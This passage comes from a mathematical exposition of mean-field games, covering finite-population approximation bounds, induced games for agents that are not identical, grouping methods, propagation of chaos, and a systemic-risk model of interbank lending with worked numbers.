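If L is below 1, old errors shrink each round and the sum stays below 1/(1 − L), however long the game lasts. If L is 1, errors add up and the sum is h. If L is above 1, old errors grow each round and the sum grows like L^h.

In the epidemic L is 1.5, the slope at y = 0. It remains 1.5 when some of the healthy stay home, because fewer contacts only make the update flatter near zero. Yardim and colleagues quote a general estimate that adds up how strongly the transition probabilities depend on the population, the player's own state and the action. For the epidemic this gives 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.3. The estimate is higher because it allows for the three effects fully reinforcing each other, which cannot happen here.

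Even with the exact constant, the bound is far too high for the path that starts at 0.2. For 100 agents and ten steps, it allows an average error of 5.7 in the infected share, even though that error can never exceed 1. The true standard deviation peaks at about 0.076. The bound applies the factor 1.5 in every round, but the actual factor is that large only when almost nobody is infected.

### The gain from deviating

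An error in the population distribution affects a player in two ways. It changes the reward in the current round by at most the reward's Lipschitz constant times the error. It also changes the probabilities of the player's next state. If the transition probabilities have Lipschitz constant K, the player ends up in a different state with probability at most K/2 times the error. With rewards between 0 and 1, ending up in a different state lowers the player's future reward by at most H, the most the player could still earn.

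Adding up both effects over H rounds gives a bound on the difference between a policy's value in the finite game and its value in the continuum. The bound holds for the equilibrium policy and for any deviation, and nobody can gain by deviating in the continuum, so the gain in the finite game is at most twice this bound. (The deviating player also disturbs the population, but only by an amount of order 1/N to begin with.) In this way Yardim and colleagues obtain a gain of at most order

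H² · (1 − L^H) / ((1 − L)·√N) if L ≠ 1, and H³/√N if L = 1.

One factor H comes from adding up the rounds, and another from the rewards that could be lost because of a wrong state. The rest is the accumulated error. For a fixed horizon, the gain shrinks like 1/√N, the same rate as in the single-round drivers' game, but the factor multiplying 1/√N can be very large. For 20 rounds with L = 1.5, the expression is about 2.7 million divided by √N. Ignoring constant factors, it takes about 18 billion agents to bring it down to 20, the largest possible total reward.

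The bound is also loose in the opposite case, when the population affects rewards but not transitions. L is then 1, so the bound is H³/√N, but the gain is at most of order H/√N. Players who all use the same policy move independently of one another, so their empirical distribution in each round is that of N independent draws, and no error carries over from earlier rounds. The population also doesn't affect which states a player reaches, so only its direct effect on rewards remains. Guo and Laurière prove their approximation theorem for this case. They assume only that rewards are continuous, so they show that the error tends to 0 but give no rate.

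### When long games need exponentially many players

Yardim and colleagues construct a game in which the exponential growth with the horizon occurs, so it is not only a weakness of the proof. Players start on the left or on the right with probability 1/2 each. In every odd-numbered round, each player chooses action A or B and moves to a state that records the side and the choice. In every even-numbered round, each player moves to the left or the right at random, with probabilities that exaggerate the current split. If slightly more than half of the players are on the left, a player's chance of going left exceeds one half by a multiple of the surplus, and it reaches 1 when the surplus is large enough.

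In the continuum the split is even and stays even, and the only equilibrium is to toss a fair coin between A and B. A finite group of N players almost never starts exactly even. With probability at least 1/10, its initial distribution differs from an even split by at least 1/√N in total variation. The average imbalance then grows at least like 5^h over 2h rounds. For a million players, fivefold growth every two rounds turns an imbalance of one in a thousand into one of order 1 in about nine rounds. Having a hundred times as many players would delay this by only about three rounds.

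After on the order of log N rounds, all players are on the same side in every second round. The rewards are set so that tossing a coin then earns a constant amount less per round than the best choice. A player can exploit this without seeing the others, because they can infer where everyone is from their own position. The total gain from deviating is therefore proportional to H unless N is at least of order 2^H. In a more complicated version of the game, N must be at least of order (L − ε)^H for any ε > 0 to avoid this, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the transition probabilities.

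The lower bound rules out a better guarantee based only on Lipschitz constants, but it does not apply to every game with L above 1. The exponential loss occurs only if the update keeps magnifying errors along the path the equilibrium follows and the resulting imbalance lowers the rewards. The left-right game stays at its point of greatest instability forever, while the epidemic that starts at 0.2 leaves its unstable region within three steps.

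An epidemic that starts with a single case stays near zero for much longer. If one of a million agents is infected and everyone always goes out, the continuum's infected share y starts at 0.000001, grows by a factor of almost 1.5 per round, and ends at 0.625. In the finite group, the first patient or the first few may recover before infecting anybody else. The probability that the disease dies out early is about 28%, almost the same for a thousand agents as for a million. In those cases the continuum's long-run prediction is wrong by 62.5 percentage points. For roughly the first 20 rounds the error is too small to notice, because the infected share is tiny on either path. Each 1.5-fold increase in population size delays the visible disagreement by one round.

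Yardim and colleagues point out that even in the left-right game, a simple policy works well for the finite group. It is a fixed rule, different from the mean-field equilibrium, under which a player who deviates gains on average only order (log N)/H per round. Long games with many players are therefore not necessarily hard to play, but solving the continuum version can give the wrong policy for them.

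Discounting limits the damage but does not remove it. In a *stationary* equilibrium, the population distribution stays constant over time and players discount future rewards by a factor γ per round. If the update never increases the distance between two distributions, Yardim and colleagues show that the gain from deviating is at most of order (1 − γ)⁻³/√N. For every γ between 1/√2 and 1, they also construct games that violate this condition and in which the gain is at least of order N^(−log₂(1/γ)). Halving 1/√N takes four times as many players, but halving the lower bound takes about 96 times as many when γ is 0.9 and about 6 × 10²⁰ times as many when γ is 0.99.

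### General state spaces and infinite horizons

*Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost* (Saldi, Başar and Raginsky, 2016) proves an approximation theorem that seems at first to conflict with these lower bounds. The theorem covers games with infinitely many rounds and discounting, and states can be numbers, positions or more general objects. For every ε there is a number N(ε) such that, in any game with at least N(ε) players, no player can gain more than ε by switching from the mean-field equilibrium policy to another policy based on the round and their own state.

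This is consistent with the theorem, which puts no bound on N(ε). With bounded costs and a discount factor β, the total discounted cost after round T is at most a constant times β^T/(1 − β), so one can cut the game off at a T that depends on ε. In each round up to T, the empirical distribution converges to the continuum's as N grows. If the rules are Lipschitz with finitely many states, the error bound above also gives a rate. When βL exceeds 1, the errors affect the discounted cost most around the round in which L^T reaches √N, and the gain from deviating is at most of order N^(−ln(1/β)/(2 ln L)). With L = 1.5 and β = 0.9, this is N^(−0.13).

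General state spaces also make the existence proof harder. Two policies that differ only on a set of states with probability zero are equivalent, so Saldi and colleagues apply Kakutani's theorem to joint distributions of states and actions instead of to policies. They take this technique from Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal. The proof mainly requires continuous costs and transition probabilities and a compact set of actions. If costs are unbounded, they must also grow slowly enough for discounting to outweigh their growth.

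The approximation theorem requires two further conditions. First, a small change in the population must cause only a small change, in total variation, in the distribution of a player's next state. This excludes a rule that moves every player exactly to the population's average position, because total variation ignores how close two positions are. Adding normally distributed noise to the new position makes the rule meet the condition. Second, the equilibrium policy must be continuous in the player's state. Every policy is continuous when there are finitely many states. But suppose that agents in the epidemic differ in frailty, measured on a continuous scale, and that those above a threshold stay home. This policy is discontinuous at the threshold, so the theorem does not cover it.

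### Players who observe the whole distribution

In the theorems so far, the equilibrium policy depends on the date and the player's own state. That is enough in the continuum, where everyone can predict the path of the population distribution, but a finite population strays from that path. The three-round epidemic with 100 agents, exactly 20 of them infected at the start, has an equilibrium where everyone goes out. An agent who knows only the date and their own state cannot gain by deviating from it. An agent who also sees the number of infected would stay home in the second round whenever that number is 31 or more. For a healthy agent, this happens about one time in six, and the gain is about 0.002 on average.

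In *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games* (Höfer, Soner and Yılmaz, 2025), every player observes the distribution of the others. A strategy must then be optimal from every possible distribution at every date, including those that the equilibrium never reaches. The unknown is therefore a value function V(t, x, m) of the date, the player's state and the population distribution, rather than a single path. Players choose their own transition probabilities and are penalized for changing state quickly.

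With finitely many players, an equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy exists under the model's assumptions. It is not always unique, but if the cost of changing state is sufficiently convex, it becomes unique once the time steps are short enough, even without a monotonicity condition. Players rarely find it worthwhile to change state in a short step, so each player's best choice depends only weakly on the others' choices in that step. How short the steps must be can depend on the number of players and the length of the game.

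Höfer and colleagues also prove that the equilibria of the finite games converge to that of the continuum, whereas Saldi and colleagues go only from the continuum to the finite game. Höfer and colleagues extend each finite game's value function beyond the grid by linear interpolation, as for the drivers, and show that the extended functions converge uniformly to V. The strategies also converge uniformly. The theorem requires costs that are Lipschitz in the distribution, short time steps and a short total duration, with limits that do not depend on N. The total duration must be short because the theorem does not assume monotonicity. In continuous time, V can develop a singularity after a finite time without monotonicity or a similar condition.

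Observing the distribution becomes essential when nobody knows the transition probabilities exactly. If the recovery probability could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, an infected share of 0.2 would move in one step to between 0.248 and 0.288, even in the continuum, so a plan for exactly 0.268 could be poor. *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies players who guard against the worst probabilities in a given set and respond to their own state and the observed distribution. In this setting, every mean-field equilibrium with a continuous strategy is an approximate Nash equilibrium for large N, and limits of finite-game equilibria are mean-field equilibria.

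Liang and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to prove that the finite games have equilibria, but they prove existence for the continuum only under the assumption that some sequence of these equilibria converges. A strategy is now a function on all population distributions, and such functions can oscillate faster and faster as N grows, like the sine in the sellers' market. The strategies therefore need not share a modulus of continuity, which the compactness argument behind Lions's theorem requires.

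## A thousand agents who are not quite alike: averaging before extending

The agents in the epidemic were interchangeable, but in a group of a thousand people some are frailer than others, and some infect more of the people they meet. An agent's risk then depends on who is infected as well as how many, so population lifting fails, as it did when one of the drivers had a lorry. Yardim and He average out these differences before lifting. Their method turns any finite game into a continuum game, the *induced mean-field game*, which approximates the original well only if the agents were nearly alike.

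### Averaging over orderings and over agents

Let Rᵢ(s, a; x₁, …, x_K) be the reward of agent i in state s after action a, where x₁, …, x_K are the states and actions of the K = N − 1 others. *Symmetrization* replaces this reward with its average over all orderings of the others:

Sym Rᵢ(s, a; x₁, …, x_K) = (1/K!) Σ_σ Rᵢ(s, a; x_σ(1), …, x_σ(K)).

The result no longer depends on the order of the others, so we can lift it and extend it from the grid to all population distributions, as we did for the six drivers. This gives one function for each agent, and the average of these N functions is the reward R̄ of the induced game. The same steps turn the agents' transition probabilities into a single rule P̄, but here we use Kirszbraun's theorem for the extension.

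For example, three agents decide whether to go to a park. Agent 1 dislikes company there and minds meeting agent 2, who has a dog, twice as much as meeting agent 3. Agent 1's reward for going is 1 − (2x₂ + x₃)/3, where xᵢ is 1 if agent i goes and 0 otherwise. Agents 2 and 3 each earn 0.7(1 − q) for going, where q is the share of the other two who go, regardless of which ones they are.

| Others in the park | Agent 1's reward | After averaging over orderings | After also averaging over agents |
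|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 3 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging over orderings gives agent 1 a reward of 1 − q. Averaging over the three agents then gives 0.8(1 − q), since (1 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3 = 0.8. A straight line through these values extends the average to every share q.

In this example, symmetrization has the same effect as giving the other two agents equal weight, but only because the reward is linear. If agent 1's reward were the square of the one above, it would be 4/9 with only agent 3 present and 1/9 with only agent 2, for an average of 0.278, whereas equal weights would give 0.25.

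### How unlike the agents are

Two numbers measure how much the averaging changes the game. The number α is the largest total variation distance between any agent's true transition probabilities and those of P̄. The number β is the largest difference between any agent's true reward and R̄. Both maxima are taken over all agents, rounds, states, actions and arrangements of the other agents. In the park β is 0.267, because agent 1 earns 0.667 when only agent 3 is there, while R̄ is 0.4.

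If the game is exactly symmetric, α and β are both 0. Total variation is at most 2, and rewards between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so every finite game is "α,β-symmetric" with α at most 2 and β at most 1. The label is therefore informative only when both numbers are small.

Yardim and He prove that an equilibrium policy of the induced game is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original, and they give an explicit bound on the error. We can see where the terms come from by repeating the epidemic's calculation with unlike agents. If L is again the Lipschitz constant of the population update, the gain from deviating over H rounds is at most of order

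H·β + H²·α + H²·(1 + L + … + L^(H−1))·(α + 1/√N).

The term H·β arises because an agent's reward in the induced game can be off by up to β in every round. The term H²·α comes from errors in predicting the agent's own next state. In each round the agent ends up in a different state from the predicted one with probability at most α/2, and this can change its later rewards by up to H in total. The last term comes from errors in the population distribution. Besides the sampling error of order 1/√N, each round now adds an error of up to α, and later rounds multiply both by L.

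Adding agents reduces only the sampling error. In a game of 20 rounds, where the largest possible total reward is 20, a β of 0.01 allows a deviating agent to gain up to 0.4, because the induced game's total reward can be off by 0.2 for the equilibrium policy and by another 0.2 for the deviation. An α of 0.01 allows a gain of up to 1.9 from errors in the agent's own state alone, not counting any drift of the population. So small differences in how agents move can matter more than equally small differences in what they earn.

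The error can be small even when β is large. Suppose 1,000 agents sit in a circle, and choosing A earns an agent 1 if the neighbour on the left also chooses A, and 0 otherwise. After averaging, the reward for choosing A is the share of all the others who choose A. If the left neighbour is the only other agent who chooses A, the true reward is 1 and the averaged reward is 1/999, so β is about 0.999. But if every agent chooses A with probability p, the left neighbour chooses A with probability p and the expected share of the others who choose A is also p, so the averaged game gives exactly the right expected reward.

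This works for any one-round game. When all the others draw their actions independently from the same mixed strategy, every ordering of a given list of actions is equally likely, so a reward and its symmetrization have the same expected value. The only remaining differences are between the agents' own symmetrized rewards. Over several rounds the argument can fail, because particular agents affect one another's states and the orderings are no longer equally likely.

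### One dominant agent

Averaging can also produce a smooth continuum game with the wrong equilibria. Suppose 999 followers and one leader choose between A and B. A follower earns 1 for making the same choice as the leader and 0 otherwise. The leader earns 1 for B and 0 for A, whatever the followers do. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses B.

When we average a follower's reward over all orderings of the others, each of them is equally often in the leader's place. The reward becomes the share of the others who make the same choice as the follower. Averaging over the 1,000 agents then gives

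R̄(A, q) = 0.999q and R̄(B, q) = 0.999(1 − q) + 0.001,

where q is the share choosing A. Both functions have Lipschitz constant 0.999, so the induced game is perfectly well behaved. It has equilibria at q = 0, q = 1 and q ≈ 0.5005. At q = 1 everyone chooses A, but in the finite game the leader would gain 1 by switching to B, and every follower would then want to switch too.

The problem shows up in β, which is 0.999, but not in the smoothness of R̄, because averaging spreads the leader's influence over a thousand agents. The average gain from deviating can also hide the problem. When everyone chooses A, it is only 0.001, since 999 of the 1,000 agents cannot gain anything. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (Cont and Hu, 2025) uses this average as its measure of error and distinguishes it from the usual requirement that no individual player can gain much.

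In a game that unfolds over time, a leader can cause every agent to make the wrong choice. For example, suppose each agent starts in the east or the west by a coin toss, and the followers then move to the leader's side. Finally, each agent either stays and earns 1 minus the share of agents who arrived on the same side, or leaves and earns 0.25. In the induced game, an agent moves east with a probability close to the share of agents already there. The population remains evenly split, so staying earns 0.5 and everyone stays. In the finite game, all 1,000 agents end up on one side, where staying earns 0, so each would gain 0.25 by leaving. Here β is 0, but α is 1.998, almost the maximum.

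### Learning without building the continuum game

With 1,000 agents, there are 999! orderings of the others, too many to list. But we can estimate a policy's value in the induced game without computing P̄ or R̄.

Suppose that all three agents go to the park with probability 0.3. Over many days, agent 1 earns 0.7 on average when going, and the other two earn 0.49 each. The average over the three agents is 0.56, which is exactly the induced game's reward of 0.8 × (1 − 0.3). No separate averaging step is needed, because random play already averages over the orderings and pooling the agents' records averages over the agents. The extension is not needed either, because a finite group only produces distributions on its grid. With a curved reward, the average over these random grid points would differ from the reward at exactly 0.3 by the familiar sampling error.

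For games with several rounds, Yardim and He use *temporal-difference learning*. The learner keeps an estimate Q_h(s, a) of the total reward from round h onwards for an agent who takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. After each observed step with reward r, next state s′ and next action a′, the learner moves Q_h(s, a) a little towards r + Q_{h+1}(s′, a′). Meanwhile, all agents must follow the same policy and occasionally try every action, because an action that nobody takes leaves no data. The number of estimates depends on the numbers of rounds, states and actions, but not on the number of agents.

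These estimates describe the finite game, so they can differ from the induced game's values even after unlimited observation. This bias comes from the same sources as the equilibrium error, namely α, β and the sampling error for N agents.

A learner must improve its policy as well as evaluate it, and repeated improvement need not lead to an equilibrium. The convergence theorem therefore assumes that the rewards satisfy the monotonicity condition, now summed over state-action pairs, and that the population does not affect the transition probabilities.

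The earlier argument for uniqueness also works over several rounds if we assume that other agents don't affect an agent's transitions. Let two policies π and π′ produce the population paths m and m′. Under this assumption, a single agent who uses π′ while everyone else uses π is in each state with the probabilities given by m′, so the agent's expected total reward is the sum of m′ₕ(s, a)·R̄(s, a, mₕ) over all rounds, states and actions. If both policies are equilibria, adding the two equilibrium inequalities gives the same inequality as in the one-round game, which the strict condition rules out whenever the paths differ. Without the assumption, m′ would no longer describe where the agent goes, and the inequalities would not combine in this way. The three-round epidemic, which has several equilibria, violates the assumption.

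In the published version, which they presented at a conference on learning and control in June 2025, Yardim and He put the number of samples needed for an ε-Nash equilibrium at order ε⁻⁶, up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε takes about 64 times as many samples, and reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about a million times as many. More samples do not reduce the bias, so there is no benefit in making ε smaller than the bias.

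### The experiments

Yardim and He tested the method on three benchmark games with thousands of agents: rock-paper-scissors, an epidemic game and a taxi game. They altered the games so that the agents were no longer all alike. They measured success by *exploitability*, the gain available from deviating, which they plot during training but don't tabulate at the end. They conclude that the results support the theory.

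The three games test the convergence theorem to different degrees. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where wins and losses have equal and opposite payoffs, the sum in the monotonicity condition is always 0, so the game only just meets the weak version of the condition. The epidemic game violates the theorem's assumption about transitions, so good results there would suggest that the algorithm works more widely than the theorem guarantees, but they cannot confirm the theorem.

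### Several groups instead of one average

When agents fall into clearly different types, a single average discards information the analyst may have. In the market where half of the sellers had the cost x²/2 and the other half x², the continuum game with two types had low-cost sellers producing 4/7 and high-cost sellers 2/7. If we average the costs instead, every seller has the cost 0.75x² and produces 0.4 in equilibrium, at a price of 0.6. In a large market at that price, a low-cost seller gains 0.02 by producing 0.6 instead, and a high-cost seller gains 0.01 by producing 0.3. These gains do not vanish as the number of sellers grows.

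Cont and Hu therefore divide the players into K groups and average only within each group, which gives a mean-field game with K populations, each with its own representative player. They describe Yardim and He's method as a single-population approximation in which players draw their initial states independently from one distribution. Cont and Hu's own theorem instead allows each player a different fixed initial state. Their bound on the average gain from deviating is the sum of two errors. As the groups get smaller, the error from replacing each finite group with a continuum usually grows, while the error from treating the members of a group as identical usually shrinks.

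Their example is a market of firms that choose how much to produce and how much raw material to order. A share p of the firms pays one price for the material, and the rest pay another. Splitting the firms into their two types multiplies the finite-group error by √p + √(1 − p), which is 1.41 for equal shares, but removes the error from treating unlike firms as identical. The split has the smaller total bound whenever the number of firms exceeds

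N* = constant / (p(1 − p)·(difference in price)²).

Halving the price difference quadruples N*, and changing the split from 50–50 to 10–90 multiplies it by 2.8. The formula is conservative, since for equal shares the two bounds already cross at about 17% of N*. But both are upper bounds, so the true errors could cross somewhere else.

With many different types, Cont and Hu look for the grouping that minimises the total bound. If the players differ only in their reward parameters and the population is large, this is close to *K-means clustering*, which chooses K groups to minimise the mean squared distance between players' parameters and their group's average. For a single parameter spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best groups are K equal intervals. The error from treating the members of each group as identical then falls in proportion to 1/K, while with finitely many states and actions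 the finite-group error grows like √(K/N). The two errors balance when K is of order N^(1/3), which is ten groups for a thousand players and a hundred for a million, up to a constant factor.

Making the type part of each player's state would restore exact symmetry without grouping, but the empirical distribution must then approximate a distribution over types as well as states and actions. In Cont and Hu's general bound, going from three dimensions to four changes the error from order N^(−1/3) to N^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many players instead of 8.

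### Leaders and networks

Grouping does not solve the problem of a dominant leader, because the leader would form a group of one, and a continuum poorly approximates one person whose choice affects everyone. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games Beyond Perfect Homogeneity* (Laurière, 2025) describes models that keep such a player separate. In a *major–minor* game, a continuum of minor players faces one major player whose state influences them. In the east–west example, the minor players' distribution would follow the leader to one side, so it would remain random even in the continuum. In a *Stackelberg* game, the leader commits to a strategy first, and the population responds to it.

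Other games have no dominant player, but a network determines who affects whom. *Heterogeneous Mean Field Games and Local Well-posedness* (2025) places the players on the nodes of a graph and treats all players on the same node as one type. Graphon games, which Laurière also covers, replace a large network with a function W(u, v) that gives how strongly players with labels u and v interact. Each player then faces their own weighted distribution of the others instead of one distribution shared by everyone. Cont and Hu point out that a graphon model starts from a given pattern of interaction, while their method starts from a finite game and has to choose the groups.

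*On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) instead groups agents that are exactly interchangeable. Two agents have the same type if some relabelling of agents, states, actions and observations exchanges them and changes the values of every possible policy only by the same relabelling. This grouping can be the opposite of what α and β suggest. A thousand sellers with slightly different costs would generally form a thousand types, although one average describes them well. In the circle of 1,000 agents, moving everyone one seat along changes nothing, so all have the same type, even though β is 0.999.

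## Banks that lend to each other: the limit in continuous time

The epidemic moved in rounds, but bank reserves change all the time. Carmona, Fouque and Sun model this in *Mean Field Games and Systemic Risk* (2013), where N banks borrow from one another and from a central bank. Let Xⁱ be the logarithm of bank i's reserves, so that a rise of 0.01 is an increase of about 1%, and let X̄ be the average over all N banks. Over a short time dt, the log reserve changes by

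dXⁱ = a(X̄ − Xⁱ)dt + αⁱdt + σdWⁱ.

The first two terms are the *drift*, the predictable part of the change. A bank below the average borrows from the others in proportion to the gap, and one above it lends. Each bank also chooses the rate αⁱ at which it borrows from the central bank, with a negative αⁱ meaning that it lends. The last term is *Brownian noise*. Over a time dt, dWⁱ is a normally distributed shock with mean 0 and variance dt, independent of all earlier shocks and of the other banks' shocks. A shock common to all banks would keep the average random even in the continuum. The typical size of dWⁱ is √dt, which is much larger than dt when dt is small, so the reserves follow a continuous but jagged path.

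Let u = X̄ − Xⁱ be the bank's gap. Up to a final time T, the bank pays at the rate

½α² − qαu + (ε/2)u² = ½(α − qu)² + ½(ε − q²)u²,

and at T it pays another (c/2)u². The right-hand side is easier to interpret. Borrowing at the rate qu is cheapest, and any gap that remains costs extra. Carmona and colleagues assume q² ≤ ε, since otherwise a bank could profit from straying. They suggest that a regulator could set q through its fees.

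### Lifting the drift and the cost

Both the drift and the cost depend on the other banks only through X̄, the mean of the empirical distribution. Writing mean(m) for the mean of a population distribution m, the lifted functions are

b(x, m) = a(mean(m) − x) and f(x, α, m) = ½α² − qα(mean(m) − x) + (ε/2)(mean(m) − x)²,

with the bank's own α added to b. These formulas make sense for every m that has a mean, so there is nothing to extend.

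In the continuum, a representative bank with log reserve Y faces the population distribution μₜ. If nobody uses the central bank, then

dY = b(Y, μₜ)dt + σdW, where μₜ is the distribution of Yₜ.

This is a *McKean–Vlasov equation*. Unlike in an ordinary equation with noise, the drift depends on the distribution of the solution. The equation for the banks is easy to solve because the pull toward the mean averages to zero over the population, so the mean stays constant. If all banks start at 0, the equation becomes dY = −aY dt + σdW.

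Lacker (2018) points out in *Mean field games and interacting particle systems* that we can't solve for each starting point separately and then average over the starting points, as we could with an ordinary equation. If all banks start at 1, they stay around 1, but if half start at 1 and half at −1, those at 1 drift toward 0.

### When the limiting equation has one solution

Lacker's conditions use the distance d₂ between two distributions, a variant of d₁ that takes the square root of the smallest possible mean squared distance moved. The drift must satisfy

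|b(x, m) − b(x′, m′)| ≤ L(|x − x′| + d₂(m, m′)),

and if the size of the noise also depends on x and m, it must satisfy the same inequality. The starting values must be independent draws from one distribution with a finite variance. The banks' drift meets the condition with L = a, because the means of two distributions are never further apart than d₂.

To prove that there is exactly one solution, Lacker starts with an arbitrary path μ of distributions, solves the now ordinary equation for a bank that faces it, and calls the resulting path of distributions Φ(μ). A solution of the McKean–Vlasov equation is a fixed point of Φ. If two banks face different paths μ and ν but receive the same shocks, the Lipschitz condition limits how far apart they can drift, and the result is

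D(t; Φ(μ), Φ(ν))² ≤ C ∫₀ᵗ D(s; μ, ν)² ds,

where D(t; μ, ν) measures the distance between the two paths up to time t. Applying Φ k times multiplies the squared distance by at most (CT)ᵏ/k!. This tends to 0 as k grows, even if CT is large, so repeated application of Φ converges to a single fixed point. The proof can do without Kakutani's theorem, which the epidemic game needed, because nobody optimises here yet.

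### Comparing each bank with a copy

*Propagation of chaos* means that interacting players who start out independent are still almost independent at later times when N is large. The standard proof gives each bank an imaginary copy. *Propagation of chaos for Hölder continuous interaction kernels via Glivenko-Cantelli* (2016) credits this method to Alain-Sol Sznitman. The copy Yⁱ starts at the same point as Xⁱ and receives the same shocks, but it responds to the limiting distribution μₜ instead of the actual banks. The copies don't interact, so they are independent of one another. It remains to show that each bank stays close to its copy.

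Suppose the drift is an average over pairs, so that b(x, m) is the average of β(x, y) over y drawn from m. For the banks, β(x, y) = a(y − x). Let β change by at most L(|x − x′| + |y − y′|) between two pairs. When we subtract the equation for Yⁱ from the one for Xⁱ, the noise cancels, and the difference Xⁱ − Yⁱ changes at the rate

(1/N) Σⱼ [β(Xⁱ, Xʲ) − β(Yⁱ, Yʲ)] + { (1/N) Σⱼ β(Yⁱ, Yʲ) − b(Yⁱ, μₜ) }.

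The first sum is at most L times the sum of bank i's distance from its copy and the average distance over all banks. The expression in braces is a sampling error. Given Yⁱ, it compares an average over independent copies with its expected value, so its typical size is K/√N for some K that does not depend on N. (The term with j = i adds only an error of order 1/N.) Let e(t) be the root mean squared distance between a bank and its copy, which is the same for all banks by symmetry. Then

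e(t) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ [2L·e(s) + K/√N] ds, and therefore e(t)² ≤ (K²/N) · ((e^(2Lt) − 1)/(2L))².

So the mean squared error is of order 1/N. The exponential plays the same role as the powers of L in the epidemic. *Optimal coupling for mean field limits* (2010) states the classical theorem for Lipschitz β and starting values with finite variance, and notes that the joint distribution of any fixed number of players approaches that of independent copies.

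For the banks without a central bank, the error can be worked out exactly. All N differences Xⁱ − Yⁱ are equal, and their mean square is

(σ²/N) ∫₀ᵗ (1 − e^(−as))² ds.

With a, σ and t all equal to 1, the exact mean square distance between a bank and its copy is 0.168/N, so a bank is typically 0.13 away from its copy when N is 10 and 0.04 when N is 100. The general bound is about 26 times larger because it allows for interactions that drive banks away from their copies, whereas lending pulls them back.

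*Abstract Formulation of Mean-Field Models and Propagation of Chaos* (2025) mentions models with jumps or collisions, where there may be no natural way to give the copy the same noise. Proofs for these models can instead compare the probability distributions directly.

The continuum can have a small mean squared error and still miss rare events. Carmona and colleagues count a bank as defaulting if its log reserve falls to −0.7 before time 1. With σ = 1, a bank that neither borrows nor lends defaults with probability 48%. When ten banks lend to one another at the high rate a = 10, their reserves stay close together and usually none defaults. But lending cancels out in the average log reserve, which moves like Brownian noise of size σ/√N for any a. This average reaches −0.7 with probability 2.7%, and then almost all the banks default together. This cannot happen in the continuum, where the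 average never moves. For 100 banks the probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹², so the omission matters only for small groups.

### One equation runs backward and the other forward

Now let the banks choose their borrowing from the central bank. In the continuum, let v(t, x) be the lowest expected cost from time t onwards for a bank with log reserve x, and let m(t, x) be the density of banks at x. Write m̄ for the mean of the population at time t. The mean-field game then consists of two equations:

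−∂v/∂t = (σ²/2)∂²v/∂x² + min over α of { [a(m̄ − x) + α]·∂v/∂x + f(x, α, m) },

∂m/∂t = (σ²/2)∂²m/∂x² − ∂/∂x( [a(m̄ − x) + α*(t, x)]·m ),

where α* is the choice of α that attains the minimum in the first equation.

The first is a *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation*. It runs backward in time because the cost from now on depends on what can still happen. At time T nothing more can happen, so v(T, x) is the final cost (c/2)(m̄ − x)², and we work back from there, as in the last round of the epidemic. The second is a *Kolmogorov* or *Fokker–Planck equation*, which counts the banks that flow into and out of each small range of reserves. It runs forward because we know the banks' reserves at time 0.

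In general, neither equation can be solved before the other, because the cost depends on where the population will be, and the population's movement depends on how the banks minimise their costs.

The banks' game is an exception because its drift is linear and its costs are quadratic. Try v = ½η(t)(m̄ − x)² + κ(t), where η and κ depend only on time. The best borrowing rate is then

α* = (q + η)(m̄ − x).

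Averaged over all banks this is 0, so the population mean stays constant whatever η turns out to be. Inserting v and α* into the first equation and collecting the terms in (m̄ − x)² gives

η′ = 2(a + q)η + η² − (ε − q²), with η(T) = c.

This is a *Riccati equation*, which has the square of the unknown on the right. The remaining terms give κ′ = −½σ²η with κ(T) = 0, so κ is the expected cost of future shocks.

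### Where the 1/N terms come from

With N banks, a single bank's choices affect X̄. Suppose that every other bank borrows from the central bank at B(t) times its own gap. All N gaps add up to 0, so the others' gaps add up to −u, and together the other banks borrow at the rate −Bu. The average therefore moves at the rate (α − Bu)/N, apart from noise. Subtracting the bank's own drift au + α gives

du = −[(a + B/N)u + (1 − 1/N)α]dt + noise.

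The factor 1 − 1/N appears because a bank that borrows one unit also raises the average by 1/N. The term B/N accounts for the other banks' reaction. When one bank falls below the average, it lowers the average slightly, so the others borrow less, which closes a little of the gap.

Whether the other banks react in this way depends on the kind of strategy. In a *closed-loop* equilibrium, each bank commits to a rule that responds to the current reserves of all banks. In an *open-loop* equilibrium, each bank commits to a plan that depends only on the starting values and the shocks. If one bank deviates from its plan, the others' borrowing from the central bank does not change, so the effect of the deviation has no B/N term.

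In both cases the equilibrium borrowing rate is [q + (1 − 1/N)η]u, but with different Riccati equations for η:

closed-loop: η′ = 2(a + q)η + (1 − 1/N²)η² − (ε − q²)

open-loop: η′ = (2(a + q) − q/N)η + (1 − 1/N)η² − (ε − q²)

Both equations have the terminal condition η(T) = c, and both converge to the continuum's equation as N grows. For the same η, their right-hand sides differ by ηB/N, where B = q + (1 − 1/N)η. This difference is the effect of the other banks' reactions. It vanishes as N grows because a change in one bank's state moves the average by only 1/N as much, which leaves the others little to react to.

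Carmona and colleagues omit the term −q/N from their open-loop equation. They substitute the other banks' borrowing rates before differentiating with respect to the reserves, which lets part of that borrowing respond to a deviation. Their closed-loop equation is correct, and the omission doesn't affect the limit.

All three equations have the form η′ = 2pη + kη² − r, with solution

η(t) = [rθ + c(√R − pθ)] / [√R + (p + kc)θ], where R = p² + kr and θ = tanh(√R·(T − t)).

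### Ten banks and a hundred

Take a = q = σ = T = 1, ε = 10 and c = 0, and let all banks start at 0. The table gives a bank's equilibrium borrowing rate at time 0 per unit that it is below the average.

| Strategies | 10 banks | 100 banks | Continuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop | 2.447 | 2.588 | 2.604 |
| Open-loop | 2.498 | 2.594 | 2.604 |
| Difference | 0.051 | 0.006 | 0 |

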